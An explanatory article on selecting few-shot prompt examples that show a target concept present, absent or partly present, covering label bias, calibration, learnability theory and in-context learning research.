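# Choosing few-shot examples that show a target concept present, absent and partly present

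## What does it mean for a prompt's examples to cover present and absent cases?

A few-shot prompt gives a language model several worked examples, each an input with its output, followed by the input the model is to handle. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction or a question. Models often answer better with a few examples than with none, even though their weights, the numerical values learned in training, don't change. This adaptation is called in-context learning, a term Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020 in the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3.

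In their survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) define in-context learning as a model's capability to predict the correct answer to a query given a set of example pairs. In their notation, the pairs are a random sample of the task's inputs and outputs. People who write prompts usually pick a few cases by hand instead, which also settles how many contain the target concept, how many lack it and how many come close. Whether that mix matters is a separate question from whether examples help at all.

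Suppose that a shop wants to sort customer messages by two target concepts, "refund request" and "late delivery". (A target concept is whatever the model has to find or decide about in an input.) A short few-shot prompt for the job could read:

```
List the topics in each message: "refund request",
"late delivery", both, or none.

Message: My parcel came nine days late. I want my money back.
Topics: refund request, late delivery

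Message: Do you sell this lamp in green?
Topics: none

Message: The kettle leaks. Please refund me.
Topics:
```

The model continues the text after the last "Topics:", and the right continuation is "refund request". The word "none" in the second example is a null output, which means that nothing was found. In another format, the null output might be an empty list.

### Combinations and partial cases

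Two targets can be present or absent in four combinations:

| Refund request | Late delivery | Message | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | My parcel came nine days late. I want my money back. | refund request, late delivery |
| present | absent | The kettle leaks. Please refund me. | refund request |
| absent | present | My order was due last Friday and still isn't here. When will it come? | late delivery |
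| absent | absent | Do you sell this lamp in green? | none |

The prompt above has examples of only the top and bottom rows, so its examples don't show that one target can occur without the other. The message about the kettle, which the model has to sort, contains only one of them.

An example is positive or negative relative to a target. The kettle message would be a positive example for "refund request", because its input contains the target and its output reports it, and a negative example for "late delivery". With k targets, each present or absent, there are 2^k combinations: 4 for two targets, 8 for three, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Sixteen examples could show every combination of four targets once, but at most half the combinations of five.

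Some messages don't fit cleanly into any row. In "The jacket is too small. Could I get my money back if I returned it?", a dissatisfied buyer asks whether a refund is possible but doesn't request one yet. A shop that counts only actual requests would want "none" here, while one that sends every question about refunds to the same desk would want "refund request". A partial example like this one has an input that meets some but not all of the target's conditions, and its output shows how the shop labels such cases. The term also covers inputs that contain some of several targets, as in the two middle rows of the table.

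### Three meanings of "negative"

Writers on prompting use "negative" for at least three different things, and findings about one of them need not carry over to another.

The target is often absent from an example's input. The lamp message, for instance, contains no refund request, so its correct output is "none". From here on, "negative example" means a correct example of this kind.

The text can also deny the target, as in "I don't want a refund, just send me a new lid." The correct output is again "none", even though the message contains the word "refund" and much of the phrasing of a real request.

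The displayed answer can also be wrong, as when "The kettle leaks. Please refund me." is paired with "none". This is a wrong-answer example if the prompt marks the answer as incorrect, and a mislabelled example if the prompt presents it as correct. Most experiments on wrong labels use mislabelled examples. Sentiment datasets add to the confusion because they use "negative" as the name of the class for unfavourable reviews.

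Negation in a prompt's examples can lower accuracy even when every label is correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested prompts containing 32 examples from SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. They negated some inputs to reverse their sentiment and updated the labels to match, so that a positive sentence beginning "I can say" became a negative one beginning "I can't say". With all 32 examples edited, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B (2023) and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B (2024). Replacing the same inputs with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered accuracy only mildly, so the loss of useful examples cannot fully explain the drop. Accuracy hardly changed for the largest models in the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the smaller models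 learn the reversal itself as part of the rule, though they don't claim to have worked out the mechanism.

### Counting errors

Whether negative examples help depends on which errors one counts. Suppose that the shop runs 1,000 messages through a model and that 200 of them contain a refund request (the figures are invented):

| Model's output | Request present | Request absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
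| "refund request" | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| no refund request | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 100 messages in the upper right are false positives, reports of a refund request where there is none. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 150/250 or 60%. Recall is the share of real requests that the model finds, 150/200 or 75%. Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, is 85%, mostly because the model correctly labels 700 absent cases. Many papers give a single figure, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and equals 0.67 here.

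Now the shop adds negative examples to its prompt, and the false positives drop from 100 to 40. If we treat the model as scoring each message and reporting a request whenever the score passes a cut-off, this drop could have two causes. One is a threshold shift, in which the new examples raise the cut-off for all messages and so remove correct reports along with false positives. The other is better discrimination, in which the new examples move the scores of messages with a request further from the scores of messages without one.

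| | Requests found (of 200) | False positives (of 800) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 150 | 100 | 60% | 75% | 85.0% | 1.82 |
| After a threshold shift | 114 | 40 | 74% | 57% | 87.4% | 1.82 |
| After better discrimination | 150 | 40 | 79% | 75% | 91.0% | 2.32 |

The last column gives d′, a measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, calculated as z(recall) − z(false-positive rate). The false-positive rate is the share of the 800 absent cases that the model reports as requests, and z converts a proportion to the matching point on a standard normal curve. The measure assumes that both groups of scores follow normal curves of equal spread, which is only roughly true of real scores. The threshold shift raises precision and accuracy but leaves d′ unchanged. A study that reports only fewer false positives and higher accuracy therefore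 hasn't shown that the model got better at telling the two kinds of message apart.

Showing a model both present and absent cases tends to give mixed results. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested three models on recognising light verb constructions, phrases such as "take a walk" in which the noun carries most of the meaning. The zero-shot prompt led to a habit of answering "no" to everything, which avoids false positives but misses every true construction. Adding one positive and one negative example for each of several verbs largely ended this habit. GPT-OSS-20B then correctly classified 85.7% of the true constructions, and 91.8% and 75.5% of two sets of negatives. Llama 3.1 8B did well on the true constructions but still answered "yes" too often on the negatives. Balancing the examples therefore did not balance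 the errors, although an uneven split can push answers towards the majority label.

### What an example conveys

The examples in the shop's prompt show the output format (topic names separated by commas), the possible labels, the kind of input to expect, and the rule that links an input to its label. Only the rule affects what counts as a refund request. A negative example can help just by showing that "none" is a possible output, and almost any message without a refund request would do that. To help the model tell refund requests from other messages, the example has to convey something about the rule.

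Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested these ingredients separately. They ran six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with sixteen examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the usual inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the input. Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, did about as badly as no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned the link between, say, a glowing review and the word "positive" in training, and that the examples mostly helped them identify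 the task.

Taken literally, this would make careful choice of negative examples rather pointless, since a mislabelled one would do nearly as well.

The finding about the label set has held up. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, none instruction-tuned, eight examples that all carried the same label. On items that needed the other label, accuracy was at most 12%. When the examples carried nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the right answer. Models like these would be unlikely to answer "none" if the prompt never showed it. The effect may be weaker in ordinary use. A chat format shrank it considerably in one instruction-tuned Llama model, and Liu tested nothing above 8 billion parameters. The finding about missing labels also has a recent counterpart in *Seeing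 the Unseen* (2026), where examples without labels gave worse results than a zero-shot prompt at detecting illicit promotion.

The claim that correct labels hardly matter has held up less well. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) examined 17 datasets individually and found large differences that the averages had hidden. On average, accuracy dropped by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, but the drop ranged from slightly below zero on one dataset to 0.8 on hate speech. Where the drop was small, the model was often barely better than guessing, so correct labels could make little difference.

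Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probability that a model gives to the right label, which can fall even when the model's top answer stays the same. Random labels almost always lowered this probability where correct examples helped. The paper attributes the earlier result to the use of exactly sixteen examples, almost no large models, and tasks on which performance was close to chance. In the most telling test, models had to name the writer of private messages exchanged by two of the researchers. No model could know the answer from training, yet Llama 2 models did clearly better than chance from examples alone. Similarly, a model can't know a shop's unusual definition of a refund request from training, but may be able to learn it from examples.

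Model size explains much of the disagreement. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish recognising a familiar task from learning a new link between inputs and labels. When the labels were random, models could only recognise the task, and performance stayed flat as models grew. When the labels were arbitrary numbers, models had to learn the link from the examples, and performance rose with model size and the number of examples. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, flipped every label in the prompt but not the test labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models' scores barely changed.

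Flipped labels change the answers of later small models, but the models don't learn the flipped rule. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% over eight datasets without examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labeled examples, and 52.8% when the labels were flipped. Wrong labels were therefore worse than no examples, whereas in the 2022 work they were usually better. The two results do not contradict each other outright, because the 2022 labels were random, which leaves some correct by chance, and flipping is harsher.

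Wrong labels on examples can even override written definitions. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B sort reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve categories. When they reassigned labels among the examples but kept the original definitions in the prompt, F1 fell from 0.806 to 0.430. When they instead changed the definitions and kept the old labels on the examples, F1 measured against the new definitions was 0.392, and it rose to 0.793 once the examples matched those definitions. A shop that rewrites its definition of "refund request" but leaves last year's examples in the prompt may well keep getting answers that follow the old definition. Mishra and colleagues reassigned whole labels, so they did not test whether examples can shift the boundary of a single category, which is what a negative example close to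 that boundary is meant to do.

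## What can be learned about a concept from positive examples alone?

Suppose the shop puts only real refund requests into its prompt, each with the output "refund request". These examples fit the shop's definition, but they also fit the rule "answer 'refund request' to every message", and adding more of them would not change that. Positive examples can refute a rule that is too narrow, because such a rule misses at least one message that belongs to the concept, but they can't refute a rule that covers the whole concept and other messages too.

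Learning theorists have known since the 1960s that having only positive examples can make a concept impossible to learn. Bayesian models of learning offer more hope, because a run of positive examples can make a broad rule improbable without ever contradicting it. Whether it does depends on how the examples were chosen.

### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold analysed the problem in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). A "language" here is any set of items, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the messages that count as refund requests. An opponent secretly picks a language from a list that the learner knows, then reveals its members one by one. The opponent chooses the order and may repeat items, but every member must eventually appear. After each item, the learner names a language from the list. The learner identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, its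 guess is correct and never changes.

Gold proved that no learner can be guaranteed to settle on the right language from positive examples alone if the list of candidates contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. A smaller list shows why. Suppose the candidates are the set of all whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … and the finite sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on. An opponent who chooses the examples shows 1 until the learner guesses {1}, then shows 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then moves on to 3. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, the opponent keeps repeating the same number, and the learner never identifies the finite set it is being shown. If the learner makes all of them, the opponent shows every whole number, but the learner keeps guessing finite sets and never settles on the infinite one.

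In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which lists of languages a learner can handle from positive examples alone. Each language on the list needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members. Any other language on the list that lies entirely inside the first must lack at least one member of this set. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale in the list above, since any handful of numbers also fits inside some finite set. In the list made up of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the number 6 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6. A learner succeeds on this list by always guessing the multiples of the smallest number seen so far. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) note in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that most lists fail Angluin's test.

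Negative examples remove the obstacle. Suppose the opponent now has to show every possible item, inside or outside the language, with a correct label. The learner can always guess the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong language differs from the right one on at least one item, so the learner rules it out once that item appears, even if the language is too broad. Only finitely many languages come before the right one on the list, so the learner eventually settles on the right one. This works for every countable list, provided that the learner can check whether an item belongs to a language.

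Producing new members of a language is easier than identifying the language. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable list of infinite languages, a learner that sees only positive examples can reach a point after which everything it produces is new and correct. It can do this by staying well inside the boundary. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that if the learner must also be able to produce all the remaining members, the task again becomes impossible for most lists, at least for a large class of generators that includes next-word predictors. They also showed that negative examples make it possible. The hard part is therefore finding the boundary, which a model needs for sorting messages but not for writing another typical refund request.

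### Detecting hallucinations

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) extends Gold's result to false statements by language models. K is the set of all true statements, and G is the set of statements a model can produce. A detector sees true statements one at a time and can ask whether any given statement is in G. It must settle on the right answer to whether G contains anything outside K.

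They proved that a detector can do this from true statements alone exactly when Gold's learner could identify K. One half of the proof is simple, because a detector that has identified K can check the model's statements against it one by one. The other half turns any detector that works from true statements alone into a learner. The learner treats each candidate for K as a language model's output and uses the detector to test whether that "model" hallucinates. Positive examples eliminate the candidates that leave out something true, and the detector eliminates those that include something false, which positive examples alone cannot do.

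With labelled false statements, detection is always possible, and the method is very simple. The detector raises the alarm if any statement labelled false is in G. If the model can produce a falsehood, that falsehood will turn up in the labelled stream sooner or later. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback, which includes judgements that an answer is wrong. (Their introductory example of an impossible list is the list of multiples described above. This is a slip, since that list is learnable, but the theorems don't depend on it.)

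Neither half of the theorem transfers directly to a short prompt. The impossible cases need an infinite list of candidates, but a shop choosing between a dozen definitions of "refund request" has a finite list, and every finite list passes Angluin's test. Gold's learner also starts with no information about which candidates are plausible, while a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about refunds. The favourable half assumes that every possible item eventually appears with a label. A prompt with four negative examples doesn't guarantee this, and none of the four might address the mistake the model is going to make. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs, and their framework doesn't include prompts. The theorems do establish that positive examples never contradict a rule that is too broad, but whether a model will adopt such a rule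 has to be tested.

### The size principle

Three refund requests in a row would be a strange coincidence if the target concept were "any message at all". Bayesian models of concept learning turn this intuition into a formula. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, trace it to work by Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths in 2001. If someone draws n examples at random from the concept itself, then a hypothesis h that covers |h| items gives those examples the probability

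P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n

as long as h covers all of them, and zero otherwise. A small hypothesis spreads its probability over fewer items, so each example that fits it counts more in its favour. After n positives, a narrow hypothesis has gained a factor of (size of broad / size of narrow)^n over a broad one.

Take an invented batch of 200 messages. Forty of them are complaints about a product, and ten of those forty ask for money back. The narrow hypothesis is that "refund request" means the ten, and the broad one is that it means all forty complaints. The prompt contains positive examples that all ask for money back:

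| Positive examples | Probability if narrow | Probability if broad | Odds for narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 1/40 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 1/100 | 1/1,600 | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 1/1,000 | 1/64,000 | 64 to 1 |

If the learner initially thought both hypotheses equally likely, the narrow one now has a probability of 64/65, or about 98%. Even if the learner initially thought the broad one ten times as likely, the odds now favor the narrow one by 6.4 to 1. The rule "every message" covers 200 items, so the three positives favor the narrow hypothesis over it by (200/10)^3, or 8,000 to 1.

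The shop could add one negative example, "The vase arrived scratched. Please send me another one", with the output "none". This message is a complaint but doesn't ask for money back, so the broad hypothesis predicts the wrong label and its probability drops to zero, whatever the odds were before. If the learner expects one label in twenty to be wrong, this example still favours the narrow hypothesis by 19 to 1. The question about the green lamp would not have helped, because both hypotheses already exclude it. The shop also can't rely on random negatives to include a useful one. If the narrow hypothesis is right, only 30 of the 190 messages without the target fit the broad hypothesis, so it would take about four random negatives to have an even chance of including one.

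The calculation for the positives assumes that someone drew them from the concept. Suppose instead that an employee takes messages from the inbox in the order they arrived and labels each one. The chance that a particular message comes up is then the same under both hypotheses, and both predict the label "refund request" for a message that asks for money back. Each positive therefore multiplies the odds by 1, so the odds stay the same however many positives the learner sees. A negative example that fits the broad hypothesis but not the narrow one still refutes the broad one, because the refutation depends only on the label.

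Hand-picked examples can mislead a learner because people who write prompts tend to choose clear cases. If the shop wants all forty complaints but illustrates them with the three most obvious demands for money, a learner that assumes the examples were drawn at random will favour the wrong hypothesis by 64 to 1.

Some evidence suggests that the principle describes people. It implies that a feature shared by few things should count for more in judgements of similarity than a feature shared by many. Peterson and Griffiths tested this on 32 sets of word comparisons and five sets of photographs. The average correlations between the number of things sharing a feature and the feature's weight were −0.43 and −0.63 for two groups of word sets, and about −0.42 for the photographs. They also recount an argument by Daniel Navarro and Amy Perfors that the pattern can arise without random sampling if people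 prefer features shared by things that resemble one another. But that argument concerns how people organise what they know, and doesn't justify drawing such a strong conclusion from three hand-picked messages.

### Do language models narrow a concept down?

A language model might perform this kind of inference without anyone having programmed it to. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that each training document comes from a hidden "concept", such as the conventions of a short biography, in which a name leads to a nationality. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", its prediction is then an average over possible concepts, weighted by how well each one explains the prompt:

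p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Xie and colleagues proved that the weight of every rival concept shrinks exponentially as examples are added, provided mainly that each example favours the true concept over the rival by more than the error caused by the prompt's odd format. The format is odd because real documents rarely string unconnected examples together. An example can't distinguish two concepts that give it the same probability. The inputs count as evidence along with the outputs, because in this framework the concept generates the whole example. The size principle depends on the same assumption. The proof also assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that the true concept occurred in it. In small networks trained on artificial text, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, roughly as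 predicted.

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on the number game, in which a computer program produces a few numbers up to 100 and the player judges whether it would also produce another. After 2, 16 and 4, the size principle favours "powers of two" (7 members) over "even numbers" (50 members) by about 364 to 1, and people do tend to choose the narrower rule. With a plain prompt, the models mostly failed to narrow the concept as the number of examples grew. Llama-3-8B answered "yes" to 85% of all questions, compared with 24% for people. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples.

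GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.98 when asked directly about properties such as being even or a power of two, so missing knowledge doesn't explain its result. When the prompt listed the relevant properties of each number, GPT-4o answered much as people do, and most of the other models also moved towards the smaller hypothesis, though less consistently. Prompts that rely on positive examples might therefore work better if they spell out the definitions the model should choose between.

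Models can also generalize too narrowly. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave the same game to OpenAI's o1-mini. After seeing one number, o1-mini accepted almost no others, whereas people extended the concept to nearby numbers and to numbers that shared a property. After four examples, its answers matched a Bayesian model's about as closely as people's did. Its answers best fit a strategy of always picking the hypothesis that makes the examples most probable, which for a single number is the set containing only that number. Removing the size principle from the Bayesian model made it a worse match for o1-mini but a slightly better one for people, so the principle may not drive people's answers in this game either. All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, and larger current ones may behave differently.

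What a model learned in training can also rule out many of the concepts that would fit the examples. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, showed five small open models lists of four words from one category, such as birds or prime numbers. Each list raised the probability of other words from its category much more than that of words outside it. A single linear transformation of the words' average representation predicted much of the change inside the model, even for categories not used to fit it. They infer that the models have learned which features usually matter when things appear together, for example that two words both name birds rather than that both have a vowel as their second letter. However, the categories were familiar and the task was to continue a list. Such knowledge is less help with a shop's own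 definition of a refund request.

### Learning logical rules from labelled examples

Artificial rules make it possible to control exactly what a model could know in advance. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of labelled bit strings. Each bit stands for a feature that is present or absent, and a hidden rule determines the label. Every sequence had a new rule, so the network had to learn it from the examples. The table gives the accuracy on the last input of a sequence for some of the rule classes:

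| Rule class | The label is "present" when | Inputs per sequence | Always giving the commoner label | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | all of certain conditions hold | 70 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Disjunction | at least one of certain conditions holds | 70 | 69.8% | 100% |
| Three-term DNF | at least one of three conjunctions holds | 100 | 55.6% | 95.2% |
| Majority | most of the relevant features are present | 100 | 55.5% | 91.5% |
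| Parity, 2 relevant bits of 10 | exactly one of the two features is present | 140 | 50.6% | 53.7% |

Under a parity rule, neither relevant feature predicts the label by itself. For example, a shop might want to flag messages that mention a refund or a late delivery but not both. The failure on parity wasn't due to a lack of examples, since a simple network trained directly on the same number reached 100%.

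Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested teaching sequences, which are sets of labelled examples that only one rule in the class fits. A conjunction with k conditions has a teaching sequence of k + 2 examples. To see how this works, suppose that a message counts as a refund request if the customer asks for money back and bought the item from this shop, and that late delivery and an angry tone are irrelevant. Each of the four features can be required, forbidden or ignored, which gives 3^4 = 81 possible conjunctions. Four examples single out the right one:

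| Asks for money back | Bought here | Late delivery | Angry tone | Label | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | present | 16 |
| yes | yes | no | no | present | 4 |
| no | yes | no | no | absent | 2 |
| yes | no | no | no | absent | 1 |

The positives show that late delivery and tone don't matter. They leave four possible rules: both remaining conditions together, either one alone, and "always present". No further positive example could eliminate any of these. A learner that started with equal odds for all rules and applied the size principle would give the right rule a probability of 64% after the two positives. Adding the two negatives makes the right rule certain. Each is a near miss, a negative example that differs from a positive one in a single decisive respect.

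Transformers trained on sequences that began with a teaching sequence labelled all later inputs correctly, even for parity rules with few relevant bits. Transformers trained only on random examples still needed more examples after receiving a teaching sequence for a conjunction. A transformer trained on both kinds of sequence learned to use whichever method suited the sequence it received. An efficient set of examples may therefore help little if a model hasn't learned to treat examples as carefully chosen. Bhattamishra and colleagues leave open whether language models can exploit such sets on practical tasks. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B on random examples of conjunctions and majority rules. With up to seven features, these models did at least as well as the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar example.

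GPT-4 did better with more examples and more familiar features. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) had models learn the meaning of invented adjectives from about 75 objects, such as "medium blue rectangle", with the correct labels shown after each group. On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 was right 98.7% of the time and people 93.2% for rules that combine an object's own features. For rules that compare an object with others in its group, such as "the only blue object", GPT-4 was right 73.7% of the time and people 79.2%.

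GPT-4 sometimes gave correct labels without having the correct rule. When it also had to state its rule, its final statement was equivalent to the true one for 44.1% of the simpler rules and none of the comparative ones. It did badly on all three rules of the form "one or the other but not both". For "circle or blue, but not both", it proposed circles that are either large and green or medium and yellow, which fitted 71% of the labels it had seen.

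Simpler rules are easier to learn in context. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) gave four models ten positive and ten negative examples of the invented quantity word "bnik". In one negative example, Alice has 3 of 10 apples, which does not count as "bnik" of them. They measured complexity by the number of operators in the shortest formula for the concept, so "less than 5" has one and "between 5 and 10" has three. As the number of operators rose from one to five, average accuracy fell from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B and from 83% to 66% for Gemma-2-9B. They left out complex concepts that almost match simpler ones, because a model that had learned "more than 5" would score almost perfectly on "more than 5 but not 7". Real definitions often differ in rare cases like this, and a test on typical inputs would miss the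 difference.

How we measure simplicity is partly a choice. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), a paper on learning and logical complexity, cites work by Fausto Carcassi and Jakub Szymanik on networks that learn Boolean categories. In that work, how strongly complexity was linked to learning effort depended on which operators counted as basic.

Models also seem to prefer a simple rule when a more complex one fits equally well. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits", and it consistently followed the first rule. In a prompt with only positive examples, this preference could work against the size principle, because each condition added to a conjunction narrows the concept but lengthens the rule. The simplest rule that fits a set of positives is "always present", which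 was wrong on half of the examples in every prompt in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

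## How does the share of positive and negative examples change a model's answers?

If three of the four examples in the shop's prompt contain a refund request, the output "refund request" appears three times and "none" once. This uneven split could change the model's answers to every message, including messages that have nothing in common with the examples. In some experiments the split affected the answers more than the content of the input did, and in others it had little effect. The size of the effect depends on the model, the order of the examples and how uneven the split is.

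### Frequent and recent labels

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled sentences from SST-2 and counted how often it answered "Positive" on a test set with equal numbers of both labels. When one label was more common in the prompt, the model heavily favoured it, a tendency they called majority-label bias. The model also favoured labels near the end of the prompt, which they called recency bias. After three positive examples and then one negative, nearly 90% of the answers were "Negative", so the last label outweighed the three before it. In a prompt with one example of each label, swapping their order changed accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

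Majority-label bias can make one example worse than none. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topics, a model's accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the only label it had seen. The bias also affects tasks without fixed labels. When the model had to complete facts such as a person's birthplace, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although one of those four was correct only 24.7% of the time. Even without examples, the model gave some labels more often than others. On DBPedia, it answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist", though both were equally common in the test. A model may therefore favor one of a shop's labels, such as "refund request" or "none", before anyone adds an example.

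Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, traced the majority-label and recency biases to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. They tested Llama-7B and GPT-J with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". Disabling about 1% of the heads cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. In these heads, the model seems to compare the new input with each example and copy the example's label, giving more weight to similar examples. The weights in a head add up to one, so removing a "foo" example leaves more weight for "bar". Later examples also get extra weight because of their position. Corrections based on this account reduced the majority-label bias by only 22% and the recency bias by 17%, so the account probably leaves out part of the cause. If it is broadly right, an extra "none" example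 should most affect messages that resemble it, whereas a pure threshold shift would affect all messages equally.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues found that the biases were usually a simple shift in the model's probabilities. With one SST-2 prompt, the model consistently gave "Positive" too high a probability, which produced many false positives. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 68% would have given an accuracy of 94%, because the model's probabilities already separated positive reviews from negative ones and only the threshold was wrong.

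Finding the best cut-off normally takes labelled data. Contextual calibration, the method that Zhao and colleagues proposed, estimates one without any:

1. Keep the instruction and the examples, but replace the new input with something that has no content, such as "N/A". Record the probability of each label. (They averaged over "N/A", an empty string and a mask symbol.)
2. For a real input, divide each label's probability by the probability from step 1.
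3. Choose the label with the highest result.

In symbols, the score of a label y is

score(y) = p(y | input, examples) / p(y | "N/A", examples)

Suppose that the shop's prompt has three positive examples and one negative, and that the new message is "The vase arrived scratched. Please send me another one" (the probabilities are invented):

| | "refund request" | "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.70 | 0.30 |
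| Probability for the vase message | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Score | 0.86 | 1.33 |

Without calibration the model would wrongly answer "refund request", and with calibration it answers "none". For two labels, the rule is equivalent to moving the cut-off. If p is the probability of "refund request", then p/0.70 is greater than (1 − p)/0.30 exactly when p is greater than 0.70. The new cut-off applies to every message, so calibration doesn't change how messages rank by p. Calibrating a fixed two-label prompt can therefore correct a bad cut-off, but it can't improve how well the model's probabilities separate the two classes.

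With eight SST-2 examples, the correction raised the smaller GPT-3's average accuracy from 54.0% to 82.0%. The version with 175 billion parameters already averaged 95.6% on that test and fell slightly to 95.3%, but its average accuracy on AG News, a dataset of news topics, rose from 61.0% to 85.9% with four examples.

The method assumes that the labels should be equally probable when the input is "N/A", which is doubtful if only one message in fifty contains the target. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most calibration methods also assume that each label is a single token, the unit of text that a model processes. The paper proposes calibrating on the whole label instead, which would suit the shop better because "refund request" is longer than "none".

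### Uneven prompts that do little harm

A one-sided set of examples can give better results than an even split. Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, tested 100 random sets of four examples on GPT-2 (2019) with 345 million parameters. On Amazon product reviews, sets with four positive examples averaged 87.8% accuracy, while sets with two positive and two negative examples averaged 83.3%. One-sided sets also beat even ones on SST-2, and their results varied less.

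Accuracy also varied with the number of different labels each set of examples covered. On TREC, which has six types of question, accuracy was highest when the examples covered only two types, and it fell as they covered more. On AG News, covering all four topics worked best, but covering three was no better than covering two.

These results don't fit well with a strong majority-label bias. A model that always answered "positive" would get about half the Amazon reviews right. By contrast, Liu found that in more recent small models, the labels in a prompt can override the meaning of the input. Calibration may explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues used a calibrated GPT-2 to compare ways of choosing examples. If they also used it for the label counts, calibration would have removed much of the bias caused by four identical labels. There may also have been few one-sided sets. If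 the sets were drawn without regard to label, only about six of the hundred would have been entirely positive. Zhang and colleagues warn against generalising from GPT-2.

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, ran a much broader test on 197 two-label tasks, with eight examples per prompt. They gave one label four, five, six, seven or all eight of the examples, and also tested each uneven split with the labels swapped. They used Llama-2 7B and 13B and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, with and without instruction tuning. Splits as uneven as six to two had little effect on performance or bias. Both got noticeably worse only when one label had a single example or none, and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to the imbalance.

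To measure bias, they used the relative standard deviation (RSD) of accuracy across labels:

RSD = √(average over labels of (accuracy on the label − overall accuracy)²) / overall accuracy

The relative standard deviation (RSD) of a model's accuracy across labels is zero if the model does equally well on every label. Across the full collection of 279 tasks, Llama-2 models had an RSD of at least 0.6 with two examples or none, and about 0.4 with eight. For two equally common labels, an accuracy of 98% on one and 42% on the other would give 0.4. The models' accuracy therefore differed widely between labels, although moderate changes in the split of examples made little difference.

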